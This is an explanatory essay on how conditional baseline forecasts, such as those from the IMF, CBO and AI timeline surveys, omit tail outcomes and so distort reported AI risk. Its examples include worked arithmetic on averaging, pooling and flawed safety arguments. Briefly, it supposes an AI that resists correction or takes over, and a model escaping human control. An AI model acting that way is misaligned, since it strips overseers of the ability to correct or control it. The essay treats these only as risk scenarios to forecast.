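# How leaving tail scenarios out of baseline forecasts distorts reported AI risk

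## What a baseline forecast is and how it leaves outcomes out

A baseline forecast is the central projection a forecaster publishes, usually a single path or number, such as 3 percent growth next year or human-level artificial intelligence (AI) by 2035. For most baselines, the forecaster assumes conditions such as no large war, unchanged policy, and technology that improves at about its recent pace. Readers often see the number without these assumptions. This matters more than usual for AI, because the assumptions exclude the outcomes people most fear or hope for, including human extinction and explosive economic growth.

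A recent economic forecast from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) stated its condition openly. The IMF had to write its April 2026 forecast for the world economy a few weeks after war broke out in the Middle East, and its staff found it hard to settle on consistent assumptions while the fighting continued. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) therefore replaced the usual baseline with a "reference forecast", which assumed that the war would stay limited and that its disruptions would fade by the middle of the year. The report also included two worse scenarios, one adverse and one severe, and the figure the IMF would have published had there been no war.

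| Forecast | What it assumes | World growth, 2026 | World growth, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconflict | No war | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Reference | Disruptions fade by mid-2026; oil averages about $82 a barrel in 2026 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Adverse | Oil averages about $100 in 2026, then falls back | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Severe | Oil averages about $110 in 2026 and $125 in 2027 | about 2% | 2.2% |

The 3.1 percent is a conditional forecast, which means it applies only if a stated condition is met, in this case that the war is short. An unconditional forecast weighs every outcome the forecaster thinks possible, including a long war. AI forecasters often call this their "all things considered" view. A tail scenario is an outcome that a forecaster thinks is unlikely and that is much better or worse than the central projection.

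It is unclear whether the IMF's worse scenarios were unlikely enough to count as tails. The staff wrote only that they would become more likely as hostilities went on. On the day of publication, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told reporters that the world was already "somewhere in between" the reference and adverse scenarios, as Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters. By his account, then, the IMF's central growth forecast was already somewhat too high when it came out. But the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) stated its assumption openly, with the words "Assuming the conflict remains limited in duration and scope" before the growth figure on its publication page.

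The April forecast's stated condition then failed, but its growth figure held up. In July, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) put growth for the year at 3.0 percent. By October, the war had dragged on and kept oil above $100 a barrel, yet the forecast was back at 3.1 percent because investment in AI had offset the energy shock, according to Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumed an average oil price of $95.74 for 2026, much closer to the adverse scenario's figure than to the reference forecast's. The April forecast therefore looks successful if judged on growth alone, but only because two errors cancelled out. A conditional forecast needs checking on both its figure and its condition, since the figure can prove right under circumstances the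 forecaster had set aside.

The October edition went back to the name "baseline", and included a box on the risks around it and a separate scenario for commodity and bond markets. The IMF (2025) had also published a "reference forecast" a year before the name change, when tariffs were changing too fast for the usual method. Both times, the staff used that label when they could not set a large uncertainty aside.

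### Mode, median and mean

"Central projection" can refer to the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the single most likely outcome. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the average of all the outcomes, weighted by probability. In a symmetric distribution with one peak, the three are equal, so it doesn't matter which one the forecaster publishes.

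An extreme outcome in the tail can move the mean far from the mode and the median. The IMF's three wartime growth figures for 2026 can illustrate this with invented weights: 45 percent on growth of 3.1 percent, 40 percent on 2.5 percent and 15 percent on 2.0 percent. The mode is 3.1 percent and the mean is 2.7 percent. The median is 2.5 percent, because the two lower outcomes together carry more than half of the probability. If the worst outcome were instead a 20 percent fall in world output, with the same weights, the mean would drop to minus 0.6 percent. The mode and median would not change, so a forecaster who reports either one would publish the same figure in both cases.

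People who ask for forecasts seldom say whether they want the mean, median or mode. In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) tried to infer which one forecasters had given. They tested whether nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey about people's future earnings were rational as forecasts of each measure. They could reject the mean and the median but not the mode, so respondents seem to have given the outcome they thought most likely. Forecasts of American output by Federal Reserve staff looked like means. A forecast of the mode and a forecast of the mean may differ simply because the mean takes the tail into account.

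The gap between the median and the mean can be wide in AI forecasts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the results of an old survey that asked experts by what year there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", broadly machines able to do most human jobs. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Experts chose from a menu of years that ran from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers are enough to move the mean four decades later.

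Even so, the mean isn't the right number for every purpose. Respondents in that survey could also tick "never", which can't be averaged with years, so the researcher has to leave those answers out or not use a mean. A mean can also be hard to interpret. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, gives the example of 2020, when nobody knew whether a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive in time. A projection that averages the outcomes with and without a vaccine describes neither, and the BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) warns that a range drawn around such an average may be a poor guide. A single growth figure that averages human extinction with unprecedented abundance could have much the same problem.

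### Three ways a tail drops out

A forecast leaves outcomes out most visibly when it states a condition, because readers can then ask how likely the condition is to fail. Respondents to the survey just mentioned had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which sets aside war, collapse and any earlier catastrophe. Safety plans contain conditions too. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assumes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that capability will grow without large discontinuities, meaning jumps far larger than the recent trend and the growth in inputs would suggest. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most cognitive work.)

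An assumption can still distort a forecast when readers can see it. Central banks have to assume something about their own future interest rates, and many prefer not to disclose what they actually expect. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) describes the usual ways around this. A bank can assume that rates stay where they are, but this is least realistic in a crisis, so the forecast becomes unreliable when people need it most. Or it can use the path that financial markets expect. The Bank of England did that, and in 2010 and 2011 the markets expected rate rises that never came. In both cases the bank chooses the assumption because it is convenient to state, and any error in the assumption carries over into the forecast.

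A forecast can also leave out a tail because the model or the question doesn't allow for it. The April *Outlook* (IMF, 2026) put probability bands around its reference forecast, which gave a 25 percent chance that world growth in 2026 would fall below 2 percent. The staff built the bands from historical shocks and oversampled the bad years, with particular weight on the oil crises of the 1970s. This is a serious attempt to show risk, but resampling past shocks cannot produce a kind of event that is missing from the data. The staff also modeled two AI scenarios by hand. In one, American business investment rises to 5 percent above the reference path by 2030. In the other, AI disappoints, share prices fall and world output ends up 1.2 percent lower in 2026. Neither comes near a catastrophe or explosive growth. Omitting such outcomes may be reasonable in a forecast that covers only a few years,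 but the narrow range is not evidence that they are impossible.

Models made for AI can have the same gap. *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Changing the model's parameters can speed up or slow down this loop, but it can't produce a war that cuts off the supply of chips or an AI system that escapes control, because the model doesn't include those events.

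Finally, a forecaster may give the tail a probability that the summary then leaves out. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe permanently stops AI development, and publishes a median date for AGI, perhaps 2033. Readers can't see the 10 percent in that date. The rules for settling a forecast can also leave out the tail. Imagine a contest that asks whether AI will cause human extinction by 2040 and pays out in 2041. A forecaster who answers "no" collects if humanity survives and is dead if it doesn't, so the contest can never penalize an estimate that was too low.

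An exclusion is silent when the model, the question or the summary leaves out tail scenarios and nobody tells the reader. Silent exclusions are the hardest kind to correct because the reader doesn't know that anything is missing.

### The tails that matter for AI

Which way the distortion runs depends on the tail, and also on the quantity that the forecaster is reporting.

The most obvious scenario to leave out is a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control. Omitting only this scenario makes a projection of growth or welfare too optimistic, but a model that omits it may also omit the best outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out the possible futures as a tree. If transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) never arrives, the economy carries on much as before. If it arrives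 and does not take over, growth is faster but does not explode. In this tree, the extreme outcomes occur only if AI takes over: doom if the system is badly aligned or resists correction, and what the paper calls "cornucopia" if it is well aligned and accepts correction. A forecast that assumes no AI will take over therefore excludes both extremes. It could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and nobody can tell which without putting probabilities on the missing branches.

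Extremely good outcomes can also come without any takeover, such as through cures or cheap energy. A forecast that leaves them out makes the future look worse than it should and understates what we could lose by pausing AI development.

Leaving out external shocks, such as a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, affects different forecasts in different ways. It makes a growth forecast too optimistic. It makes a timeline (a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some milestone) too early, because a war or a pandemic would mostly delay progress. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts estimated when computers might have experiences of their own, and the barrier they named most often was a catastrophe happening first. Leaving out that possibility raises the estimated chance that such computers will exist by any given year.

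If a sudden jump in capability is possible, a timeline that extends a smooth trend will put the milestone too late, and a safety plan that counts on months of warning will look safer than it is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends.

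The remaining tail scenario is a deliberate slowdown, perhaps the one that people worried about AI are most likely to forget. A forecast that assumes full-speed development overstates the danger if governments or companies might slow down and doing so would help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, and about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These are inputs to a scenario, and the paper also tries a lower figure of 25 percent for full speed. Still, they show how much a forecast can depend on the assumption of full speed. Someone who accepted the 75 and 40 percent figures and gave such a regime even odds would report a risk of about 58 percent instead of 75.

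There is still a good case for conditional forecasts, because a decision-maker usually wants to know what would change an outcome, and a single unconditional number does not help with that. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a forecast that some event has a 20 percent chance of happening, which reveals little about whether a given action would raise or lower that chance. They want forecasters to ask more conditional questions about how projections change under different policies. The BIS adds that a central bank that dwells too much on uncertainty can leave the public unsure what it thinks. But the RAND study also warns planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", and a baseline becomes one when it is reported without its conditions.

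A condition can mislead the people who rely on a forecast, or it can only make the forecast clearer, so each case needs to be judged separately. The IMF's readers in April 2026 could see the assumption about the war, compare it with the news, and use another row of the table if they did not believe it. Most AI forecasts offer no such alternative, and the decisions based on them, such as how fast to build and how much to spend on safety, depend largely on what happens if the condition fails.

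## The arithmetic of a missing tail

How much a forecast loses by leaving out a tail depends on how likely the tail is, and on how different the world would be if it happened. The law of total expectation, a standard result in probability theory, combines the two:

E[X] = (1 − p) × E[X | no catastrophe] + p × E[X | catastrophe]

X is the quantity the forecaster wants to predict, such as world output in 2050, and p is the probability of a catastrophe before then. E[X], the unconditional forecast, is the mean of X over all possible futures. The vertical bar means "given", so E[X | no catastrophe] is the mean over only the futures without a catastrophe. Most baselines are forecasts of this kind. E[X | catastrophe] is the mean over the remaining futures. E[X] is the average of these two conditional means, weighted by 1 − p and p respectively.

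The baseline exceeds the unconditional mean by p × (E[X | no catastrophe] − E[X | catastrophe]), so a forecaster can safely leave a tail out when this product is small compared with the forecast's usual error. Suppose a recession has a 2 percent chance of happening and would reduce output by 3 percent. Ignoring it makes the forecast too high by 0.06 percent of output, far less than the usual error in a long-range growth forecast. Ignoring a 2 percent chance of losing all output makes the forecast too high by 2 percent of output.

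### A catastrophe inside an average

Suppose an economy grows by 2.5 percent a year for 24 years. If output starts at 100, it ends at about 181. Now add a 5 percent chance that a catastrophe cuts output to zero before the end. Mean final output falls to 0.95 × 181, or about 172. An economy with no risk of catastrophe would reach the same level by growing at 2.28 percent a year.

The median moves even less. Half of the total probability lies below it, and the catastrophe accounts for 5 percentage points of that half. The other 45 points come from the futures without a catastrophe, which have a combined probability of 95 percent. Since 45/95 is about 47 percent, the median of all the outcomes is at about the 47th percentile of the no-catastrophe distribution instead of the 50th. If that distribution were a bell curve centered on 181 with a standard deviation of 30, the median would fall from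 181 to 179.

The same invented economy with other probabilities of catastrophe gives these results:

| Chance of zero output | Mean output after 24 years | Equivalent annual growth | Median, as a percentile of the no-catastrophe distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 181 | 2.50% | 50th |
| 1% | 179 | 2.46% | 49th |
| 5% | 172 | 2.28% | 47th |
| 20% | 145 | 1.55% | 37th |
| 40% | 109 | 0.34% | 17th |

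An unconditional average can hide the risk too. A reader who sees a growth forecast of 2.28 percent will probably assume the economy is slightly sluggish, and a forecaster who thought catastrophe impossible but expected slower growth could publish the same number. Even a 40 percent chance of losing everything would look like stagnation in the forecast. The average also counts the end of humanity only as lost output, which leaves out welfare and risk aversion. To know how likely the catastrophe is, readers need to see p itself.

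### Conditions that select some futures over others

In the growth example, the catastrophe was equally likely whether the economy did well or badly. AI forecasts are harder, because many of the people who worry about a catastrophe think it is more likely if progress is fast. A forecaster who holds this view but assumes no catastrophe removes a larger share of the fast futures than of the slow ones, which lowers the reported odds of fast progress.

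Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fast progress has a 30 percent chance of happening and would bring a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while slow progress would bring a 2 percent risk. The total risk is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 7.4 percent. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is therefore 92.6 percent, of which 24 points come from fast progress. A forecaster who assumes no catastrophe will put the chance of fast progress at 24/92.6, or about 26 percent, instead of 30, and the forecast will omit the 7.4 percent risk.

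The drop from 30 to 26 percent matters because fast progress accounts for 81 percent of the total risk (6 points out of 7.4). The condition therefore makes the most dangerous futures look less likely and leaves out what makes them dangerous. It also makes AGI look further away. If fast progress meant AGI in 5 years and slow progress meant AGI in 20, the mean wait would rise from 15.5 years to 16.1.

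Conditioning on no catastrophe can also make AGI look nearer. The essay *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* describes a forecaster, Alice, who thinks that without other disasters AGI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She thinks the same about nuclear war in a world without AGI, and believes that whichever happens first prevents the other. When asked for her median AGI date "conditional on no nuclear war first", Alice has to discard every future in which war comes first. AGI would have arrived late in most of those futures, so early dates make up more of what is left.

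The essay gives Alice's new median as 33 years, but that is the mean. The probability that AGI has arrived by time t, given that it comes before any war, is 1 − (1 − t)², with t as a fraction of the century. This reaches one half at about 29 years. If she counts the futures where war comes first as "AGI never arrives", the probability of AGI by time t is t − t²/2, which reaches one half only at the end of the century. Alice could truthfully give a median of 29, 50 or 100 years from the same beliefs. The 50-year median ignores war, and the essay argues that it is the one most people want when they ask the question.

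To get that answer, *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* proposes drawing a possible future at random. If it ends in nuclear war in year 40, for example, the forecaster draws again from the futures in which neither war nor AGI has happened by then, and repeats this until AGI comes first. For Alice, this restores the median of 50 years. One commenter objects that it is unclear what the procedure would measure if AGI and war had common causes, such as the pace of technology or the state of politics. The objection seems right, and a real forecaster would probably believe in such causes.

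Another comment on the essay gives the example of someone who expects people to land on another planet in 50 years, unless a pandemic or an economic collapse delays the landing. The worse the possible disaster, the later the expected date, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Because the forecast assumes no catastrophe, it then excludes the disaster, and the expected date jumps to an earlier one. A forecaster could therefore make the landing look sooner by becoming more pessimistic about the disaster.

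### Pooling forecasters who disagree

When forecasters disagree about the risk of a catastrophe, combining their estimates into one number can remove the tail. Suppose eight forecasters put the risk at 0.1 percent and two put it at 30 percent. This split is invented, but surveys about AI have found gaps nearly as large. The median is 0.1 percent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root, is about 0.3 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 6 percent, some 60 times the median. These differences come entirely from how the estimates are combined.

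The median has the advantage that a few strange answers, such as a mistyped number or an estimate chosen to make a point, can't move it. It also describes fairly well what a typical member of the group believes. But the two worried forecasters among the ten could raise their estimates from 30 percent to 100 percent without changing the median, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone in the group sees a serious danger.

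The geometric mean depends on how confident the skeptics are. (Forecasters usually apply it to odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities, but here the result is about 0.3 percent either way.) If the eight skeptics had good reason to say one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would fall to about 0.001 percent, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 6 percent. Anyone who thinks the skeptics are well informed will prefer a rule that responds to their confidence. However, an overconfident skeptic can lower the geometric mean just as easily, and a single answer of zero makes it zero regardless of the other answers.

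Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that the best rule for combining forecasts depends on what people report. In their example, two people observe different tosses of the same coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 in another 100. Each reports a full distribution over how biased the coin might be. The arithmetic mean of the two distributions has separate peaks near 30 and 70 percent, which makes little sense for a coin that came up heads in half of the 200 tosses. The geometric mean has a single peak at 50 percent, but it is the distribution that 50 heads in 100 tosses would produce, so it understates the strength of the evidence by half. If the observers report only the chance that the next toss is heads, averaging their two numbers works well. A published probability of catastrophe is more like that single number than a full distribution, although forecasters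 of AI risk each have far less evidence than 100 tosses would provide.

The arithmetic mean is exactly right in a different situation, where only one of several equally likely readings of a question applies and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could refer to the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30 percent for one city and 80 percent for the other, and each reading is equally likely, the overall chance of a yes is 55 percent. If two sources instead draw on independent evidence about the same case, and start from the same even odds, the correct rule is to multiply their odds, so two reports of 80 percent combine to 94 percent. Applied to the ten forecasters, that rule would put the risk below one in a trillion trillion. That figure is absurd,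 because the forecasters have mostly read the same papers and their evidence is not independent.

In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, the choice between the arithmetic and geometric means made little difference to accuracy. They also proved that, for two reports, both rules always fall on the same side of 50 percent. A record of correct yes-or-no calls therefore can't show which rule gives better probabilities. The choice matters when a decision depends on a much lower threshold. In the simplest model, a safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the loss exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the loss it prevents. If a safeguard costs 1 percent of the loss, a planner who uses the mean of 6 percent should buy it, and one who uses the median or the geometric mean should not.

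For AI risk, the arithmetic mean is probably the best average to use when deciding on precautions, because much of the disagreement seems to be about which picture of AI is correct, as with the two cities, more than about how to read the same data. This argument is weaker if the forecasters have already discussed each other's reasons and adjusted for them. With a split this wide, any single figure leaves out the most important fact about the group, which is that eight members see almost no danger and two see a great deal.

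### Several conditions at once

Forecasts often rely on several conditions at once. A projection might assume no major war, a steady supply of chips, no government halt, no sudden jump in capability and no catastrophe. If each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold and the forecast applies is only 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, even though each assumption looks safe on its own.

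The words "given that the earlier ones hold" matter because a forecaster who knows only that each condition is 90 percent likely by itself cannot work out the chance that all five hold. That chance could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no two conditions ever fail together, to 90 percent, if they always fail together, perhaps because one war would cause every other failure.

The remaining 41 percent is the chance that at least one condition fails, not the chance that the forecast is wrong. Suppose the projection gives a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2035 if all five conditions hold. The futures in which they hold then contribute 0.59 × 60, or about 35 points, to the unconditional probability. The futures in which a condition fails could add anywhere from 0 to 41 points, so the unconditional probability lies between 35 and 76 percent. A war might delay AGI, but a sudden jump in capability would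 bring it sooner. To narrow the range, the forecaster has to say what is likely to happen when the conditions fail.

### When the argument behind a low estimate is wrong

One condition applies to every forecast, including those that claim to have none: the reasoning behind it has to be sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report which puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion has really estimated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is correct. They write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, with ¬A for its being unsound:

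P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

This is the law of total expectation again, applied to a yes-or-no event. In their example, a careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds one in a million to the risk. The total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

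Putting the report's chance of error at one in a thousand is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Retraction catches only serious errors that somebody notices. In hospitals, where errors can be fatal, staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues separate mistakes in the calculations from mistakes in the model and in the underlying theory, because rechecking the arithmetic doesn't fix a model that leaves out an important process.

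The main case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists had considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their analysis took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to notice. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so in this case the conclusion was still reassuring despite the flawed argument.

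A developer's safety case for an AI system could have the same weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of its model escaping human control at one in 100,000. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and a 5 percent chance of escape in that case, the total risk is about 0.051 percent, or 51 times the company's figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change that, but a second argument that doesn't rely on the same assumptions could. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. It argued that any black holes would decay, that they would probably be harmless even if they didn't, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

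Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than the estimate, but they note that an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Allowing for such flaws changes moderate estimates little and lowers very high ones. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure of doom because of one long argument. If they allow a 20 percent chance that the argument fails, and would put the risk at 10 percent in that case, they should report about 81 percent.

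P(X | ¬A) is harder to estimate. Retraction rates are a rough guide to how often arguments fail, but nobody has a record of how often disaster follows when they do. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying figures that are too low to believe than for calculating the correct ones. The paper that introduces the formula also applies it to its own argument. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that its method was wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

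### Fat tails and single numbers

So far each catastrophe has had one size, but many real disasters vary in size. A pandemic can kill thousands of people or tens of millions. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that it is a mistake to forecast such quantities with a single number. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. The chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks roughly in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of past events never converges, however many there are. The paper's estimate of α for pandemic deaths is below 1.

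Less extreme skewed distributions cause trouble too. In one that Taleb and colleagues plot, 85 percent of observations fall below the mean, and half fall below 13 percent of the mean. A forecaster who published the mean would usually look alarmist, while one who published the median would usually look sensible but miss most of the expected harm. So a record of nearly always being right isn't enough to show which forecaster to trust. Exponential growth can produce this kind of skew, because a small error in the growth rate becomes a huge error in the final quantity.

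The mean death toll of a pandemic must be finite, because a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive. But the mean may depend mostly on events larger than any on record, which would make it almost impossible to estimate from experience.

One reply is to forecast probabilities instead of quantities. A forecaster can estimate how likely the next pandemic is to kill more than a million people without predicting the exact death toll. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend such forecasts in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They argue that precaution depends on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Without some judgment of what is likely, they say, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. Better forecasters also raise fewer false alarms. The paper illustrates this with superforecasters, who specialize in probability forecasts and have a measured record of unusual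 accuracy. On its illustrative curves, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise a false alarm in 16 percent of the harmless cases, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) answered that a good estimate of the probability of passing a threshold is little guide to the harm beyond it. For a loss X and a threshold K, they write the expected loss from events above the threshold as K × P(X > K) plus a term for how far past K the loss might go. The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of killing more than a million people. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives 10,000 expected deaths. But if the tail exponent α is 1.5, the total is 30,000, and if α is 1.1, it is 110,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but two people who agree exactly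 on the 1 percent could still differ by a factor of almost four on expected deaths because they assume different values of α.

This objection is weaker for human extinction, which has no degrees of severity. It still applies to a catastrophe defined as the death of "a large share of humanity", for which a forecaster should give probabilities for several thresholds instead of one. Tetlock and colleagues accept that assessing tails requires whole distributions and different ways of scoring forecasters. They also concede that their methods may lose most of their value as events become rarer. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that would be settled soon and whose answers experts had judged to be between 10 and 90 percent likely.

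An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but the article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI has no comparable group of past events. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures but a weaker reason to leave the risk out, since a forecast that omits it in effect assigns it a probability of zero, which past events don't support either.

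### When missing tails exaggerate the risk

The same arithmetic applies to very good outcomes. If the invented economy with a 5 percent chance of zero output also has a 2 percent chance that AI makes output ten times the baseline, the mean rises from 172 to about 204, equal to growth of 3.02 percent a year. That is higher than the original 2.5 percent, even though the chance of catastrophe is still 5 percent. A forecaster who included only the catastrophe would report too low a mean, but one who reported only the new mean would give readers no sign that a catastrophe was possible.

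Good outcomes can affect the risk as well as the average outcome. Suppose other dangers, such as pandemics, had a 4 percent chance of destroying civilization this century, and AI would halve that chance but add a 3 percent risk of its own. The total risk with AI would be about 5 percent. Someone who counted only the danger from AI would say it adds 3 percentage points of risk instead of about 1.

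Forecasters can also exaggerate risk by assuming that nobody will respond to it, which the essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* calls "sleepwalk bias". Its examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and the Y2K computer bug, which programmers spent years fixing. A statement about what will happen if nobody acts may be a useful warning, but it is a poor forecast if people are likely to act. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about Anthony Fauci, the American health official who warned in June 2020 that Covid-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. They think people should judge his statement as a signal of what could happen without action, not by whether infections reached that number.

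For AI, one such response is a deliberate slowdown. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe a proposal called Plan A, in which countries would regulate their own AI companies and verify what the others were doing. The people who proposed it give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and the risk of total catastrophe would still be about 15 percent if it did. Suppose the risk otherwise were 75 percent, the illustrative figure for full-speed development in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Including Plan A would lower the overall risk to between 63 and 72 percent, which is a real correction but would not reassure anyone who had accepted the 75 percent.

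A possible slowdown affects dates more than this. If AGI would take 5 years at full speed, and there is a one in four chance of a pause that adds 10 years, the mean wait is 7.5 years instead of 5. A forecast that leaves out the pause makes both AGI and any danger from it look closer than they are. But people don't always act on warnings in time. Tetlock and colleagues point out that microbiology textbooks had warned of something like the Covid-19 pandemic 20 years before it came. So a forecaster can't assume that a large enough danger will cause a slowdown, and has to give the slowdown a probability, just as for a catastrophe.

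## Economic projections of AI

Governments set budgets years ahead, so they need growth projections, which now include an allowance for AI. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, produces the main one. Its February 2026 outlook runs to 2036 and assumes that tax and spending laws stay generally as they are. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more people adopt generative AI, while an aging population slows the growth of the labor supply. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) projects average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

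According to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, the Congressional Budget Office added 0.1 percentage point a year to its projection of productivity growth over the coming decade to account for AI, and has published no figure for later years. The addition applies to total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it) in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three quarters of the economy. Its direct effect would be to raise gross domestic product by less than 1 percent after ten years. Lawder and Cowan reported that the estimate undercut the Trump administration's argument for lower interest rates, which relied on productivity gains from AI.

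Two forecasters could both allow 0.1 point a year for AI and hold very different beliefs. One might be fairly sure that AI will add about that much. The other might expect AI to add nothing in 99 cases out of 100 and 10 points a year in the remaining case, which also averages 0.1. CBO's allowance is probably much closer to the first, because in its January report CBO (2026) described its projections as falling "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law". An unlikely outcome has little effect on such a projection, as it does on a median.

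### Why lawmakers want a single path

CBO's baseline is mainly a benchmark for estimating the cost of bills. The law requires the agency to produce an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves. CBO (2025) explains that each estimate is a specific amount instead of a range, and that it measures a bill's effects against what would happen under current law. Lawmakers use the estimates to debate bills and enforce budget rules. A limit on the deficit would be hard to enforce if a bill's estimated cost were a range such as $10 billion to $90 billion.

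A baseline can be badly wrong and still be good for estimating how a bill would change the federal budget. Suppose AI makes the economy 10 percent larger than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects. Tax revenue will be higher than projected whether or not Congress passes a particular highway bill, so most of the error cancels out when CBO subtracts the projected budget without the bill from the projected budget with it. This is a strong argument for leaving extreme outcomes out of the baseline, and it applies to most of what Congress votes on.

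Leaving tail scenarios out of the baseline can distort a bill's cost estimate when the bill's effects depend on what AI does. A more generous unemployment benefit would cost little if AI displaced few workers but a great deal if it displaced millions. A bill that spent $10 billion on making AI safer would appear only as a $10 billion cost, because the baseline contains no catastrophe for it to prevent. Cost estimates leave out many other benefits too, since they cover only the federal budget. But lawmakers can use records of past floods to judge what a flood defense is worth, and they have no such record for AI.

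### Ranges made from the past

CBO also publishes ranges. Its February slides give a two-thirds chance that the economy will grow by 0.5 to 3.9 percent in 2026. That leaves a one-third chance that growth will fall outside the range, and the range doesn't show how far outside it could fall.

The agency has used several methods to build such ranges, and all of them rely on past data. Reviewing its own record, CBO (2023) used forecast errors going back to 1976. The typical error in its five-year growth forecasts was 1.2 percentage points, so it estimated a two-thirds chance that growth would fall between 0.6 and 3.1 percent, with a central forecast of 1.9 percent. CBO uses a different method for its budget outlooks. Its *Methods for Analyzing the Uncertainty of Economic and Budget Projections* includes work with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several variables, such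 as growth and inflation, from their own past values. For longer-term projections, Demirel (2022), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Long-Term Economic Projections*, ran simulations from another multivariable model.

CBO lists oil prices, recessions, shifts in the productivity trend and the Covid-19 pandemic among the causes of its largest errors over the past half century, so ranges based on those errors allow for similar disruptions. If AI resembles the personal computer, the ranges may allow for AI as well. But like the IMF's bands, they can't allow for human extinction or growth of 20 percent a year, because neither appears in the data.

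Treating CBO's 2023 range as a bell curve and extending it would put the chance of growth averaging more than 10 percent for five years at less than one in 100 billion, though CBO does not claim this.

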